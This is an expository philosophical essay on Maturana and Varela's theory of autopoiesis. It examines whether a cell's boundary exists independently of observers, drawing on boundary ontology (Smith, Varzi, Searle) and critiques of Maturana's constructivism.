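# Autopoietic boundaries: set by the living system or drawn by an observer

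## Autopoiesis and the two statements that seem to conflict

In theoretical biology, autopoiesis is the process by which a living system, such as a bacterium, keeps producing its own parts, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea at the University of Chile in the early 1970s to try to say what all living things have in common. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "making" or "production".

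Their essay on the subject, written in 1972, first came out in Chile as *De máquinas y seres vivos* ("On machines and living beings"). Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) then presented the idea in English in a journal article, *Autopoiesis*, together with a computer model of a minimal autopoietic system. The usual reference today is the English book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), which contains the 1972 essay, Maturana's older essay "Biology of Cognition", and an introduction for which Maturana took sole responsibility. The authorship matters here because both men signed the definition of autopoiesis, but some of the boldest remarks about observers are Maturana's own.

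The idea began in Maturana's teaching. He was a neurophysiologist known for his work on vision in frogs, but he also taught biology to medical students, and he recalls in the introduction that they kept asking what had appeared with the first living systems and stayed the same ever since. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but to know when the list was complete, he would already have had to know what a living system was. He came to think that purpose and function didn't help either, because those words relate a system to something outside it. By 1969 he was describing living systems by their "basic circularity", meaning that they produce the components that make them up. Varela thought it should be possible to state this formally, Maturana replied that a complete description in words had to come first, and the essay was the result.

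### The definition

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine but leave readers to infer the meaning of autopoiesis from that definition. Whitaker (1998) treats this as significant in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, an annotated lexicon of the theory. He argues that anyone who attributes "self-production" to a system without naming its components and the relations among them gives readers no way to check whether the term applies.

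Maturana and Varela use "machine" for a physical system whose workings can be explained by the relations among its parts, without a vital force. Such a system need not be made of metal or designed by a human. They define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, the components must continuously regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the machine a concrete unity in the space that the components occupy, which they do by fixing the "topological domain" where the network exists.

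In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) takes the bacterial cell as the simplest living system. Inside the cell, proteins called enzymes turn nutrients into lipids. The lipids assemble into a thin closed sheet, the membrane, and other proteins in it let some substances through and keep others out. The membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials close together, so the reactions can continue. These reactions produce more lipids and proteins, some of which replace membrane material that has broken down.

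The "network of processes" in the definition is this set of interlocking reactions. The molecules regenerate the network because the reactions produce enzymes that drive further reactions, including those that make enzymes. The molecules constitute a concrete unity because some of them form a membrane, so the network occupies a definite region with an inside and an outside. The word "topological" fits because having an inside and an outside depends on which things adjoin which, not on the size or shape of the whole, so a bacterium can swell or bend and still have an inside.

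Because of the requirement about the region, Maturana and Varela deny that autocatalytic processes are autopoietic. These are chemical reactions that produce the substances that speed them up. One running in a glass flask renews some of its own ingredients, but the flask keeps those ingredients together, and the reaction did not make the flask.

Maturana and Varela describe production in a cell along three dimensions. Relations of constitution determine which molecules are physical neighbours, relations of specificity determine which molecules the cell produces, and relations of order determine how fast and in what sequence the processes run. Maturana and Varela accept assigning these dimensions to proteins, nucleic acids and small metabolites respectively as an observer's convenient projection, but they do not think it reproduces how the cell works. On their account, constitution takes place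 wherever a component's structure determines what lies next to what, in the active site of an enzyme as well as in the membrane. The membrane is therefore only one part of the cell's constitution, though the most visible.

An autopoietic machine is also a kind of homeostatic machine. Homeostatic machines hold some variable steady, as a warm-blooded body holds its temperature, and an autopoietic machine holds steady the network of relations that defines it. Molecules enter, change and leave in what Maturana and Varela call "an endless turnover of components", while the pattern of production persists. That pattern exists only as activity, so it disappears when the activity stops.

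Maturana and Varela claim that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for a system to be alive. Reproduction is not part of their definition because a unity must exist before it can be reproduced, so a cell that never divides is as alive as one that does. They also rule out partly autopoietic systems. We may describe a collection of molecules as one small step short of autopoiesis, but in their view the intermediate state exists only in our description.

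### Unity, organization and structure

The definition depends on a few ordinary words that Maturana and Varela use in a narrower sense. A unity is anything distinguishable from a background. An operation of distinction is the act or procedure that separates the two. An observer, in Maturana's sense, is a being that makes distinctions and can describe them in language. The 1972 essay opens with the idea of distinction: "A universe comes into being when a space is severed into two."

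One can treat the same thing as a simple unity or a composite one. Someone tracking a bacterium through a drop of water treats it as a simple unity, a single thing with a position and a speed. A biochemist who separates out its enzymes and lipids treats it as a composite unity. Only a composite unity has an organization and a structure, since both terms concern components.

Organization means the relations that must hold among the components for the system to be of its kind. Structure means the actual components and relations that make up a particular system at a given time. A living system can replace its material and still be the same system because its structure can change while its organization stays the same. If a cell starts to build its membrane from a different lipid, for example, its organization is unchanged provided that the new membrane still encloses the reactions and the reactions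 still renew the membrane. When the cell dies, its lipids and proteins may stay in much the same places for a while, but the relations of production have gone, and what remains is a different kind of thing.

Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, point to a 1972 paper in which Varela and Maturana still used "structure" for what they would later call organization. Maturana concedes in the introduction that the 1972 essay does not separate the two terms with complete rigour. In his later account, an observer may abstract different subsets of relations from the structure of a single entity, and each subset is the organization of a different class of system. This has consequences for boundaries. A living cell, for instance, also has a mass and an electric charge, and an observer could class it by either.

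### Cell, car and crystal

Maturana and Varela contrast the cell with a car and a crystal, which are both unities but clearly not alive. A car is dynamic, like a cell, because it consists of linked processes. But the running of a car does not produce the pistons, wheels and body panels that make it a car. Other processes produced those parts beforehand, elsewhere. A crystal is a crystal of a particular kind because of the lattice formed by the relative positions of its atoms or molecules, so its spatial arrangement at a single instant is enough to identify it. A cell also has a spatial arrangement at any instant, but that arrangement does not make it autopoietic, because the cell's organization consists of relations between processes of production, and a snapshot contains no processes.

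Maturana and Varela use the car to introduce the allopoietic machine, which they contrast with the autopoietic one. An allopoietic machine's functioning has a product other than itself. A car produces movement. A more familiar example is a car factory, which produces cars rather than car factories. A crystal is neither autopoietic nor allopoietic, because Maturana and Varela reserve "machine" for unities with an evident dynamism and call crystals static.

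Allopoietic machines, they continue, depend on an observer in a way that autopoietic ones do not. The observer decides what counts as input and output, and therefore what belongs to the machine. Stafford Beer, the British cyberneticist who wrote the preface to the essay, gives the example of a car. If we regard it as a system for getting from one place to another, the water in the radiator is an input and the car's displacement is an output. But if two men push a car with a flat battery up to a second car, connect the batteries, start the engine and run it in neutral, displacement becomes an input and hotter water in the radiator becomes one of the outputs. The car is the same, but a different description makes sense because the men's purpose has changed.

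Maturana and Varela accept that one can treat an autopoietic machine as allopoietic by placing it in a larger system. A brewer may regard a yeast cell as a device that takes in sugar and gives out alcohol, while the cell goes on producing itself. In a passage that Whitaker reproduces from Varela's 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela calls the two descriptions "complementary pairs, depending on the observer's needs". An observer can therefore choose how to describe the cell, but that choice does not change the cell's organization. In Maturana and Varela's account, a car differs because its own operation gives it no identity independent of an observer's description.

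### Two glossary entries

The book ends with a glossary, and two of its entries are hard to reconcile. On page 136 Maturana and Varela define individuality as "maintenance of identity by an autopoietic machine independently from its interactions with an observer". This condenses a passage in the essay's first chapter, where they write that autopoietic machines actively maintain "an identity which is independent of their interactions with an observer", and that allopoietic machines have no individuality. In the chapter the identity is independent of the observer, but in the glossary "independently" describes its maintenance. A process can run without an observer even if an observer had to single it out, so the glossary's wording may commit them to less. Whitaker records that Varela later granted allopoietic machines "an externally defined individuality", in the 1979 book.

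In their entry for unity on page 138, Maturana and Varela define a unity as whatever is distinguishable from a background, and say that distinguishability is the only condition for existing in a given domain. They write that "the process of its distinction and determination" fixes a unity's nature and domain, whether that process is conceptual or physical.

They explain the last two adjectives on page 96 of the essay. The process is conceptual when an observer defines a unity by an operation of distinction in discourse, as a geographer might mark off "the upper valley" on a map. It is physical when the working of a unity's own defining properties establishes it and sets it apart from a background in physical space. The entry for unity therefore makes every unity, whether a cell or a valley, depend on some process of distinction, but it does not state outright that every unity needs an observer.

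The entry for individuality suggests that a cell is one thing, with its own identity, before anybody looks at it. The entry for unity raises the question of which process marked the cell off. Maturana and Varela appear to mean the cell itself when they write that the operations of an autopoietic machine specify its boundaries. Yet Maturana also holds that everything said is said by an observer, and that specifying unities is the basic thing observers do. Does the chemistry of a cell settle where the cell ends, or does it do so only once an observer has decided which components and processes to count?

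## What it can mean to call a boundary observer-independent

A boundary can be observer-independent in any of three senses, and it can be so in one sense but not another. Whether a cell's chemistry determines where the cell ends therefore depends on the sense.

The existence claim is that the boundary would be there even if nobody had drawn it or believed in it. The uniqueness claim is that the facts alone pick out one boundary among all the candidates, so nobody has to choose anything first. The weaker frame claim is that the facts fix the boundary once someone has chosen a frame, meaning the components, processes and timescale to count. Such a boundary is frame-relative, because another frame may give a different one.

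A stipulated boundary holds only because someone decided on it. It is easy to confuse with a frame-relative boundary because both involve a choice. One way to tell them apart is that someone who chooses a frame still has to find the boundary and can be wrong about where it is, while someone with the authority to stipulate a boundary can't be wrong in that way, because their decision determines where it is.

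### Five cases

A county border that runs straight across a field is a stipulated boundary. It fails the existence claim because there would be no border without people. It also fails the uniqueness claim, since the soil is the same on both sides and no other feature of the land marks the line. Adopting a frame doesn't help either, because a surveyor who looked at drainage or vegetation might find other lines, but the county would still end where the legislators said it did.

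The philosopher Barry Smith (2019) describes in *Drawing Boundaries* how Thomas Jefferson mapped a set of proposed American states in 1784 and put the Great Lakes in the wrong place. Ten states nonetheless came into being in the area, with borders that largely follow his lines. The people who adopted those lines could not be wrong about the borders in the way that Jefferson was wrong about the lakes.

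Some legal boundaries depend on both a human decision and physical facts. Smith notes that in some jurisdictions, private land extends to the mean low-water mark. Lawmakers chose that stage of the tide, but the sea and the slope of the beach determine where the line falls, and a landowner can measure it wrongly.

The surface of a crystal satisfies the existence claim. Atoms inside the lattice have neighbours on every side and atoms at the surface do not, and this would be true even if nobody had ever looked. At the scale of a hand lens, the surface seems to satisfy the uniqueness claim too, because any sensible method finds the same surface. At the scale of atoms, somebody has to decide whether a water molecule stuck to the outermost layer counts as part of the crystal. The molecule is outside if the rule is to count only atoms that belong to the lattice, and inside if the rule is to count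 whatever moves with the crystal.

A whirlpool would rotate without an observer, but it has no obvious edge. It doesn't have a surface like a crystal's, because water flows through it while the rotation persists. In the simplest textbook model, the water's speed rises in proportion to the distance from the centre up to a certain radius, then falls in inverse proportion to the distance, never quite reaching zero. Suppose the speed peaks at 2 metres per second, half a metre from the centre. The water two metres out then moves at half a metre per second. If the edge is where the speed peaks, the whirlpool's radius is half a metre. If the edge is where the speed has fallen to half a metre per second, the radius is two metres. The flow determines both radii, but it doesn't determine which one marks the edge.

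Velocity shows how something can satisfy the existence and frame claims but fail the uniqueness claim. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and neither is the passenger's one true velocity. Yet velocity does not depend on anyone's opinion, since two rocks drifting past each other in space have a relative velocity whether or not anyone measures it. The comparison is limited because, at everyday speeds, a simple subtraction converts a velocity in one frame into a velocity in another, while there is no general rule of this kind for boundaries. Knowing where a cell ends under one choice of components may therefore tell us little about where it ends under another.

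The measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler. A ruler 100 km long gives Great Britain a coastline of about 2,800 km, and a ruler 50 km long gives about 3,400 km, because the shorter ruler follows bays and headlands that the longer one cuts across. For a ruler of length ε, the measured length is roughly proportional to ε^(1−D), where D measures how crinkled the coast is. The two British figures give a D of about 1.28. For a smooth curve such as a circle, D is 1 and the measured length approaches a single value as the ruler shrinks, so the circumference of a circle satisfies the uniqueness claim. The length of a coastline does not, even though the coast would exist without surveyors and the length measured with a given ruler is a matter of fact.

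### Fiat and bona fide boundaries

Smith and Varzi (1997) draw a related distinction in *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*. They call a boundary bona fide if it follows a physical discontinuity, such as a gap, or a difference in quality between the two sides, such as a change of material or electric charge. Their examples include the surfaces of planets and tennis balls. A fiat boundary, such as a county line, comes from human demarcation and follows no such discontinuity or difference. One object can have both kinds. The North Sea's shores are bona fide, but its boundary with the Atlantic is fiat. Smith and Varzi call the distinction absolute. They hold that even a barbed-wire fence along a national border does not make the fiat boundary bona fide.

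Vogt, Grobe and colleagues (2012), in *Fiat or Bona Fide Boundary*, object that the presence of a discontinuity depends on the scale at which one looks. Their example is a cow's liver. To the naked eye it is a separate organ wrapped in tissue, but closer inspection shows that blood vessels, bile ducts and nerves connect it to the rest of the cow. A light microscope reveals many more of these connections, though the membranes of the outermost cells still seem to form a continuous boundary between one connection and the next. An electron microscope shows gaps in the membranes too, where channels called gap junctions join the interior of each cell to its neighbours. If one fiat stretch of boundary were enough to make a whole object fiat, hardly any biological object larger than a molecule would be bona fide.

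Vogt and colleagues also argue that physical discontinuity is too narrow a test. No gap separates an upper arm from a forearm, but the upper arm moves as a unit and would do so even if nobody had named it. They conclude that a boundary can be fiat from a structural perspective and bona fide from a functional one.

Smith accepts part of this criticism. He describes the outer boundary of an organism as a cloud-like formation of moving particles, and he now says that the precise surfaces we assign to organisms when we measure them are fiat. But he denies that this makes the organisms themselves fiat. We can't say exactly where Earth ends either, but it is still a separate thing, and Smith holds that something is a separate object because of the way causes hold it together. He also credits Vogt and his collaborators with showing that not every fiat boundary needs a human decision. The part of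 a mountain more than 500 feet above sea level has no physical edge at its lower limit, but it would exist without contour maps.

This is a good defence of the existence claim for organisms, but it gives up the uniqueness claim for their surfaces. The mountain example also shows that "fiat" covers two kinds of boundary. A county line is stipulated, whereas the 500-foot line is frame-relative, since people choose the height and the shape of the mountain determines where the line runs. And if causes rather than surfaces make an organism one thing, someone still has to say which causes count.

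### Intrinsic and observer-relative features

The philosopher John Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but its status as a screwdriver is observer-relative because it depends on people using it, making it or regarding it as one. His rough test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any humans or other sentient beings. In *Social Ontology* (2006), he uses the term "observer-independent" for features that pass this test, such as mass, the chemical bond and photosynthesis.

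Searle adds that a claim about an observer-relative feature can still be objectively true. It isn't a matter of taste whether something is a screwdriver or, by the same reasoning, which county a farm lies in. So the fact that people can be right or wrong about an existing boundary does not show that it would exist without them.

Searle's test for observer-independence is whether something would exist without observers. It doesn't establish that a thing has only one correct boundary. The relative velocity of two rocks passes the test, though neither rock has the same velocity in every frame. Searle also writes that "the boundaries of systems are set by causal relations", and his examples of systems include mountains, crystals and babies. Smith and Varzi, by contrast, treat Mount Everest as a fiat object, because many slightly different collections of molecules have an equal claim to the name.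 Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate existence from uniqueness, since the rock would be there without us but no fact about it makes one of those collections the mountain.

The best-known objection to Searle concerns his claim that functions are always observer-relative, even in biology. He says it is intrinsic to nature that the heart pumps blood, but calling pumping its function assumes that survival is valuable. The philosopher Larry Wright had defined a thing's function, without that assumption, as whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Ruth Millikan developed a more complex account based on the history of how things are copied.

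Searle replies that Wright's definition would make spreading germs the function of colds, since colds spread germs and would not exist if they didn't. He also argues that causes alone can't explain why we call some hearts better than others. His reply may succeed for the ordinary word "function", but it doesn't change the causal facts. If we marked off the heart as the tissue whose contraction drives the blood, that boundary would depend on a relation Searle himself calls intrinsic, though it would still be relative to the process we had chosen.

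### The sceptical view

Some writers doubt that boundaries between objects exist apart from our descriptions. One is Strozzi (2022), whose essay *Morphological stability and identity in self-organizing systems* discusses Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns move across a continuous space. He says he does not believe in any ontological criterion for telling objects apart, meaning one that lies in the things themselves. He thinks we can pick out individuals only at the level of knowledge and experience, and so of description.

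Strozzi argues partly from scale. A metal ball has a clear surface to the naked eye, but at a smaller scale, some electrons leave the ball while others join it, and it is not clear when an electron stops being part of the ball. He also points out that every concrete system is open to its surroundings, and that we can describe the same system as a set of molecules or atoms, with different parts and different relations among them.

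These are strong reasons to doubt the uniqueness claim, but weaker reasons to doubt the existence claim. The rates at which electrons leave and join the ball are facts about the ball and the air, and would be the same if nobody described them. Smith makes a related point against the idea, which he finds in the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that the number of objects in a fruit bowl depends only on how we divide up its contents. We can correctly count one orange or two orange-halves, but saying that reality contains no divisions of its own is already a claim about reality. Smith also warns that even if we grasp objects through concepts, it doesn't follow that they exist only because of our concepts.

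The sceptic can still ask what makes one frame the right one for a particular object. The replies above don't answer this, and Maturana goes further, holding that an observer specifies every unity. The uniqueness claim would still hold if every reasonable frame led to the same boundary, or if something in the system itself gave one frame priority.

### What would count as evidence in a living system

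Interventions provide the most useful evidence on the existence claim. If a biologist punctures a bacterium's membrane and its contents leak out until its reactions stop, the membrane was making a difference to the cell regardless of what anyone believed about it. Being able to move the supposed boundary without changing the organism would count against the claim. For instance, surgical atlases divide the thigh bone into upper, middle and lower parts, and anatomists could redraw those lines without changing anyone's leg.

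To test whether a boundary is unique, one has to vary the frame. A biologist could map where the concentration of salts changes, where the enzymes stop and where the material that the cell itself replaces ends. The claim of uniqueness would gain support if these lines coincided, and kept coinciding at finer resolution and over longer periods. It would lose support if they diverged for reasons other than measurement error. In the liver, membranes mark off separate cells, while the passage of small molecules through gap junctions marks off a larger group. Similarly, a hen makes the shell that protects the chick, so whether the shell falls inside the chick's boundary depends on whether we count protection or production.

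Under the frame claim, biologists must state the components, processes and timescale before looking for a boundary. Two teams using the same frame should then find the same boundary independently, within the accuracy of their instruments, and that boundary should move when the organism changes. If the teams still disagreed, the frame might be incomplete or might allow more than one answer. More than one answer is possible when the frame requires only closure, meaning that the processes in a set depend on one another to continue. If the teams could agree only by voting, their boundary would be stipulated.

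## Maturana's argument that an observer specifies every unity

Under the frame claim, somebody chooses what to count and the facts then fix the boundary. Maturana goes further and holds that until somebody has distinguished a unity, there is none for a boundary to belong to. His statements of this view range from a remark about speakers that nobody would dispute to a denial that undistinguished things exist.

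### One sentence, 1970 to 1980

Maturana (1970) opens the main part of his theory in *Biology of Cognition* with "Anything said is said by an observer." The observer speaks to another observer, who may be himself. The observer is also a human being, so whatever is true of living systems is true of him.

Maturana uses the sentence partly to stop biologists from mistaking features of their descriptions for features of the organism. He imagines two groups of thirteen workers. The first group has a leader with plans of a house. In the second, each worker has a copy of a book that never mentions a house and tells him only what to do next, given where he stands in relation to the others. Both groups build a house, but only an onlooker knows that the second group has built one. Maturana thinks genes work like the second group's book, so a biologist who calls them a description of the organism is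 attributing her own view of the organism to the genes.

In the same essay, Maturana says that to describe anything, an observer needs something else to tell it apart from. A living system changes all the time, and he writes that its identity "is maintained only with respect to the observer". This is hard to reconcile with the 1972 essay, in which he and Varela call that identity independent of interactions with an observer. Maturana also concludes that a reality of independent entities we can talk about is a fiction belonging to our descriptions.

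Maturana repeats the sentence in two papers from 1978, now beginning it with "Everything". In *Cognition*, he makes it his starting point because he has to use language to explain how living things came to have language. In *Biology of Language*, he writes that if nobody performs a distinction, "the entity that this distinction would specify does not exist". Once somebody does, the entity exists only in the domain of that distinction.

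In his introduction to the 1980 book he wrote with Varela, Maturana admits that the 1972 essay had not made the sentence fully clear, and he explains it through the operation of distinction. He also regrets having written about causal relations in 1970. He says that causality belongs to descriptions, and that talking about it had obscured how far a unity's identity depends on the operation that specifies it.

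### Distinctions and descriptions

For Maturana, an operation of distinction separates a unity from its background and gives both their properties. If a microbiologist stains a smear purple and looks for purple rods, the rods are her unities, with a colour, a shape and a length, and the clear part of the slide is the background.

Each kind of unity has what Maturana calls a phenomenal domain, meaning everything that can happen to unities of that kind. For example, whole bacteria swim and divide, while their molecules bind and split. He holds that these domains do not intersect, and that only an observer who looks at both can relate them. Suppose molecule A acts on B, B acts on C, and as a result the cell makes less of D. An observer who sees the whole chain may say that A controls the production of D. But A interacts only with B, so Maturana treats control as part of the observer's description.

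People describe things by coordinating their behaviour with other people through language, and they can go on to describe their descriptions. Maturana calls this domain of descriptions closed because any account of what lies outside it would be another description. In *Biology of Language*, he invites the reader to join him as a "super-observer" who can see both an organism and everything it says about its world. He then withdraws the invitation because no human can occupy that position.

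### The argument in steps

Maturana does not set his argument out as a list, but we can reconstruct it from these texts:

1. Every description has a describer.
2. To describe a thing, the describer has to distinguish it from a background.
3. Distinguishing the thing specifies it as a unity and gives it its properties.
4. A nervous system's own operation cannot tell perception from hallucination, so no observer can compare a unity with an original that nobody has distinguished.
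5. Therefore every unity depends on an observer.

Every description has a describer by definition, but we can't yet conclude anything from this about the things described.

It also seems right that anyone who describes something must distinguish it, provided that distinguishing it doesn't require finding its edges. In 1898 the Dutch microbiologist Martinus Beijerinck passed sap from diseased tobacco plants through a filter fine enough to stop bacteria, and the filtered sap still infected healthy plants. He had distinguished the infectious agent by what it did, without knowing where one piece of it ended and another began. He thought it was a liquid, but electron microscopes later showed that it consisted of rod-shaped particles.

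The case causes more trouble for the claim that distinguishing a thing gives it its properties. "Specify" can mean "pick out", as an address specifies a house, or "determine", as an architect's drawings specify one. Beijerinck's filter picked out the agent, but it did not make the agent liquid. Maturana could reply that there were two unities, an infectious fluid in 1898 and a rod-shaped particle later, each with the properties its own distinction gave it. But that would mean the microscopists did not find out what Beijerinck had been studying, although everybody involved would have said they did.

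Maturana gives a better reply in *Cognition*, where he writes that when an observer distinguishes a composite unity, "the operation of distinction does not characterize the implied organization". He adds that this organization, not the observer, defines the unity's medium, meaning everything the unity can encounter as a unity. So an observer who has singled out a frog still has to discover how it works and what can affect it. This makes the theory more plausible, but it means that distinguishing a composite unity determines less about it than the third step suggests.

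### Colour vision and the closed nervous system

The biological part of the argument grew out of experiments on vision. When Maturana and his colleagues studied the frog's eye in the 1950s, they assumed that there was an objective world outside the animal and that the animal perceived it. He kept that assumption in 1961, when he and Samy Frenk began to study how pigeons see shapes. He recalls in the introduction that it failed after Gabriela Uribe joined them and they turned to colour in 1964.

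Maturana's team could not account for the colours people see by mapping a coloured world onto nerve activity, because many physically different arrangements of light produce the same experience of colour. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like yellow light of a single wavelength. They tried instead to relate activity in the retina to the colours that the subject reported. According to Maturana, this allowed them to generate the observer's whole colour space, and they published the result in 1968 in what he calls a "very unknown article".

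Maturana concluded from this that to explain how the nervous system works, one had to "close off" the system and treat its activity as determined by its own structure, with the outside world only triggering changes. Perception would then specify a reality rather than grasp one that was already there.

Colour matching shows that colour experience and wavelength do not correspond one to one, but it does not show that the nervous system is closed. The human eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, and two lights look the same, in the same surroundings, when each type responds equally to both. We can therefore predict a match from the composition of the lights and the sensitivities of the cells. Scientists discovered the many-to-one relation between light and colour by measuring both.

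Maturana's later argument for closure, in *Biology of Language*, starts from a definition of the nervous system rather than from colour. He defines it as a network of neurons in which every change in activity leads to further changes in activity. An animal's muscles and senses don't break this loop, because a movement acts through the environment to change what the animal senses next. He imagines an observer small enough to stand in the gap between two neurons. One neuron would look to this observer like an output and the other like an input, yet nobody thinks the nervous system ends there. On this view, the eye is likewise an input only to someone observing the animal from outside.

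Maturana compares the animal to a pilot who lands in thick fog. The pilot's friends congratulate him on a wonderful landing, and he is puzzled, because all he did was keep the readings on a set of dials within certain limits.

The pilot comparison illustrates well what the pilot has access to, but it is a weaker argument that the outside is irrelevant, because the loop runs through an environment with hills the pilot did not put there. Maturana accepts this in his own vocabulary when he says that the plane lands only if its structure matches that of the medium. So a closed system can still depend on its surroundings for survival. His notion of closure concerns how the network changes state, not whether anything else exists.

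Maturana's remaining point is that perception and hallucination are the same kind of thing for a nervous system. If a particular pattern of activity occurs when someone sees a cat, nothing in the pattern at that moment shows whether a cat caused it. Even if this is true, the person can still find out by reaching for the cat, asking someone else in the room, or putting down some milk and checking whether it is there in the morning. Maturana writes that perception is "distinguishable from illusion or hallucination only in the social domain". Since he also holds that observers exist only in a social domain, a limit on the nervous system is not necessarily a limit on the observer.

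He could answer that the other person's report and the empty saucer reach her as further activity in the same network, and that agreement between people is only agreement between descriptions. This is a fair answer, but it has little to do with neurons and restates an old sceptical argument, which *Knowing in Self-Regulating Organisms (A Constructivist Approach)* traces back to the Greek philosophers before Socrates. If knowledge is a picture of the world, we can never check it, because we can reach the world only through more pictures. Ernst von Glasersfeld, the main advocate of radical constructivism, holds that people build knowledge from their own experience rather than copying it from an independent world. In *Distinguishing the Observer*, von Glasersfeld (1990) remarks that the sceptics' arguments are enough, without biology, to defeat claims to know the world in itself.

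For a long time, Maturana says, pharmacologists identified some hormones only by the changes the hormones caused in a female rabbit. The changes did not resemble the hormones, and nobody claimed they did. He argues that we know the world in the same way, except that we are our own rabbits. But pharmacologists learned a good deal by this method, because they could compare treated rabbits with untreated ones, vary the dose, or try another species. A probe can respond to a substance without resembling it. The analogy supports the claim that we never compare a thing side by side with our description of it, but not the claim that the thing depends on us.

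### From "said by" to "dependent on"

The four premises concern what it takes to describe a thing or to check a description of it. Even if they were all true, the conclusion about what it takes for the thing to be a unity would not follow.

Human beings have written down or thought of only finitely many whole numbers, so there are numbers that nobody has ever mentioned, though nobody can give an example without mentioning it. Similarly, a biologist can't point to an undistinguished bacterium without distinguishing it, but it would be a mistake to infer that there are none. The philosopher George Berkeley, whom Maturana cites with approval on another point, made a similar inference in the eighteenth century when he challenged his readers to conceive of a tree that nobody was conceiving of.

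Maturana could avoid the problem by claiming only that observers choose what to count, but that would be close to the frame claim, and he wants to make a stronger claim.

Maturana has two ways of resisting this objection, and they are in tension. One is to make existence depend on distinction by definition. In *Biology of Language*, he traces "reality" to the Latin *res*, "thing", says that a thing results from an operation of distinction, and concludes that reality is the domain that the observer's operations specify. These definitions make it true that nothing undistinguished is real, but they leave open whether something enclosed its own chemistry on the early Earth, before there were observers. If something did, we would only need a word other than "exist" to describe it.

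The other way is to say nothing about what lies beyond descriptions. Maturana does this in 1970, when he quotes Wittgenstein's advice to be silent about what we cannot speak of and denies that he is a solipsist, someone who believes that only his own mind exists. He says our interactions need a "substratum" to occur in, but that we can't characterize it independently of the observer. Yet if we can say nothing about the substratum, we can't deny that it contains unities, as Maturana later does, any more than we can affirm it, as a realist does.

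In *Cognition*, Maturana claims that the relations within the substratum must be "in some way" isomorphic with the relations in our descriptions, which means that the two match, element for element and relation for relation. Critical realism, a position in the philosophy of science, can start from this concession. Its supporters accept that scientists make their descriptions and that the descriptions change, but argue that experiments would make no sense unless the things under study had structures and powers of their own. If puncturing a membrane reliably stops a cell's reactions, the best explanation is that something there was holding the reactions together.

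Maturana answers that successful prediction proves only a match between two domains of our own, the one where we build a model and the one where we observe the result. But a match between a description and the substratum is either nearly trivial or commits him to more than he wants to accept. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, that any collection with enough members can be given any structure we like if we are free to choose the relations. To make a definite claim, Maturana would have to specify which relations match. The obvious candidates are causal relations, but he holds that causality belongs only to descriptions.

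### Does the theory undermine its own biology?

Maturana's theory is circular. He uses facts about neurons and cells to show that observers have no access to an independent reality, but neurons and cells are themselves unities that an observer has distinguished. If his conclusion is right, it is unclear what entitles him to rely on those facts.

In *Cognition*, Maturana considers the objection that, by assuming objectivity, he has denied it. He answers that he has defined a network of relations which, if it existed as described, would generate an observer whose descriptions have no content beyond their consistency with what other observers say and do.

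An argument of the form "if P then not P, therefore not P" is valid. Suppose we have objective knowledge of nervous systems. If that knowledge shows that creatures with nervous systems can't have objective knowledge, then we don't have it. So the circle in Maturana's argument does not refute it. Its weak point is the middle step, because colour matching and closure don't show that objective knowledge is impossible. Also, once he concludes that there is no objective knowledge, he can no longer present closure as an objective fact that a doubter has to accept.

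The German neuroscientist Gerhard Roth, who had co-edited the volume in which *Cognition* appeared, made the charge in 1988. In the passage that von Glasersfeld quotes, Roth argues that a theorist must either start with the observer and build up to a theory of living things, or start with an objective account of living things and build up to the observer. He says Maturana contradicts himself by trying to do both at once. Roth adds that the brain we observe can't be the brain that produces our observations, since according to the theory we have no access to the second one.

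Von Glasersfeld replies that a circle has no beginning, and that Maturana chose a circular theory deliberately. He compares the theorist to someone walking on a glacier in thick fog who discovers after some hours that he is treading in his own footprints. The walker could say where he started only if the fog lifted, and it can't, because it is part of how we experience anything. Von Glasersfeld also says that Maturana never placed the hidden brain in a world beyond experience, since everything said, including what is said about brains, is said by an observer.

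This removes the contradiction, because Maturana is now talking only about the brain that observers distinguish. It also removes the most interesting thing he seemed to offer, a biological explanation of why observers can't reach beyond their own distinctions. If brains are only what observers distinguish, they can't also explain how observers came to exist, except within a story that observers tell. Von Glasersfeld accepts that being coherent isn't enough to recommend such a story. He says Leibniz's philosophy, in which the world consists of mind-like units that never interact, was also perfectly coherent but was no use as a view of the world. He would judge Maturana's theory by whether its practical successes last.

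Von Glasersfeld also sees a gap in the theory. Maturana derives the observer from language, arguing that an organism becomes an observer when it makes distinctions about its own distinctions. Von Glasersfeld adapts Descartes to express this as "by distinguishing, I create myself as observer". But he argues that an organism must be able to step back from its experience and reflect in order to notice that it is repeating something, and as far as he knows, Maturana does not explain where that ability comes from.

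### Objectivity in parentheses

Maturana gave his fullest reply in two papers of 1988. He wrote one of them, *Ontology of Observing*, for an American Society for Cybernetics conference in California that October. In it he says that scientists can explain things without assuming objectivity, so he will explain cognition without doing so. He calls this putting objectivity in parentheses. He says he will still talk about cells and neurons as objects, because we have no other language, but will not use their independent existence to justify his claims.

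Maturana's description of scientific method in *Biology of Language* shows how this could work. A scientist observes a phenomenon, proposes a system that would generate it, works out what else such a system would do, and looks for that too. He describes these steps without referring to any object that exists apart from observers. A theory of the nervous system can pass this test like any other theory. This involves no contradiction, because he no longer offers the biology as knowledge of things in themselves.

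The other paper, *Reality* (1988), describes two paths of explanation. On the path without parentheses, people explain things by referring to entities that exist whatever observers do. On the path with parentheses, they treat an entity as something an observer brings forth by distinguishing it. *Maturana's Ontology of the Observer and Cultural Biology* (Ochoa-Arias, Jerardino-Wiesenborn and Paucar-Caceres, 2022), a sympathetic account, describes a scientific explanation on the second path as a mechanism that accounts for an experience, not for "the reality". Maturana concludes that we live in a "multiverse" of explanations which are "equally legitimate, but not equally desirable". When two people disagree, neither can claim privileged access to the facts, so each has a reason to reflect rather than dismiss the other.

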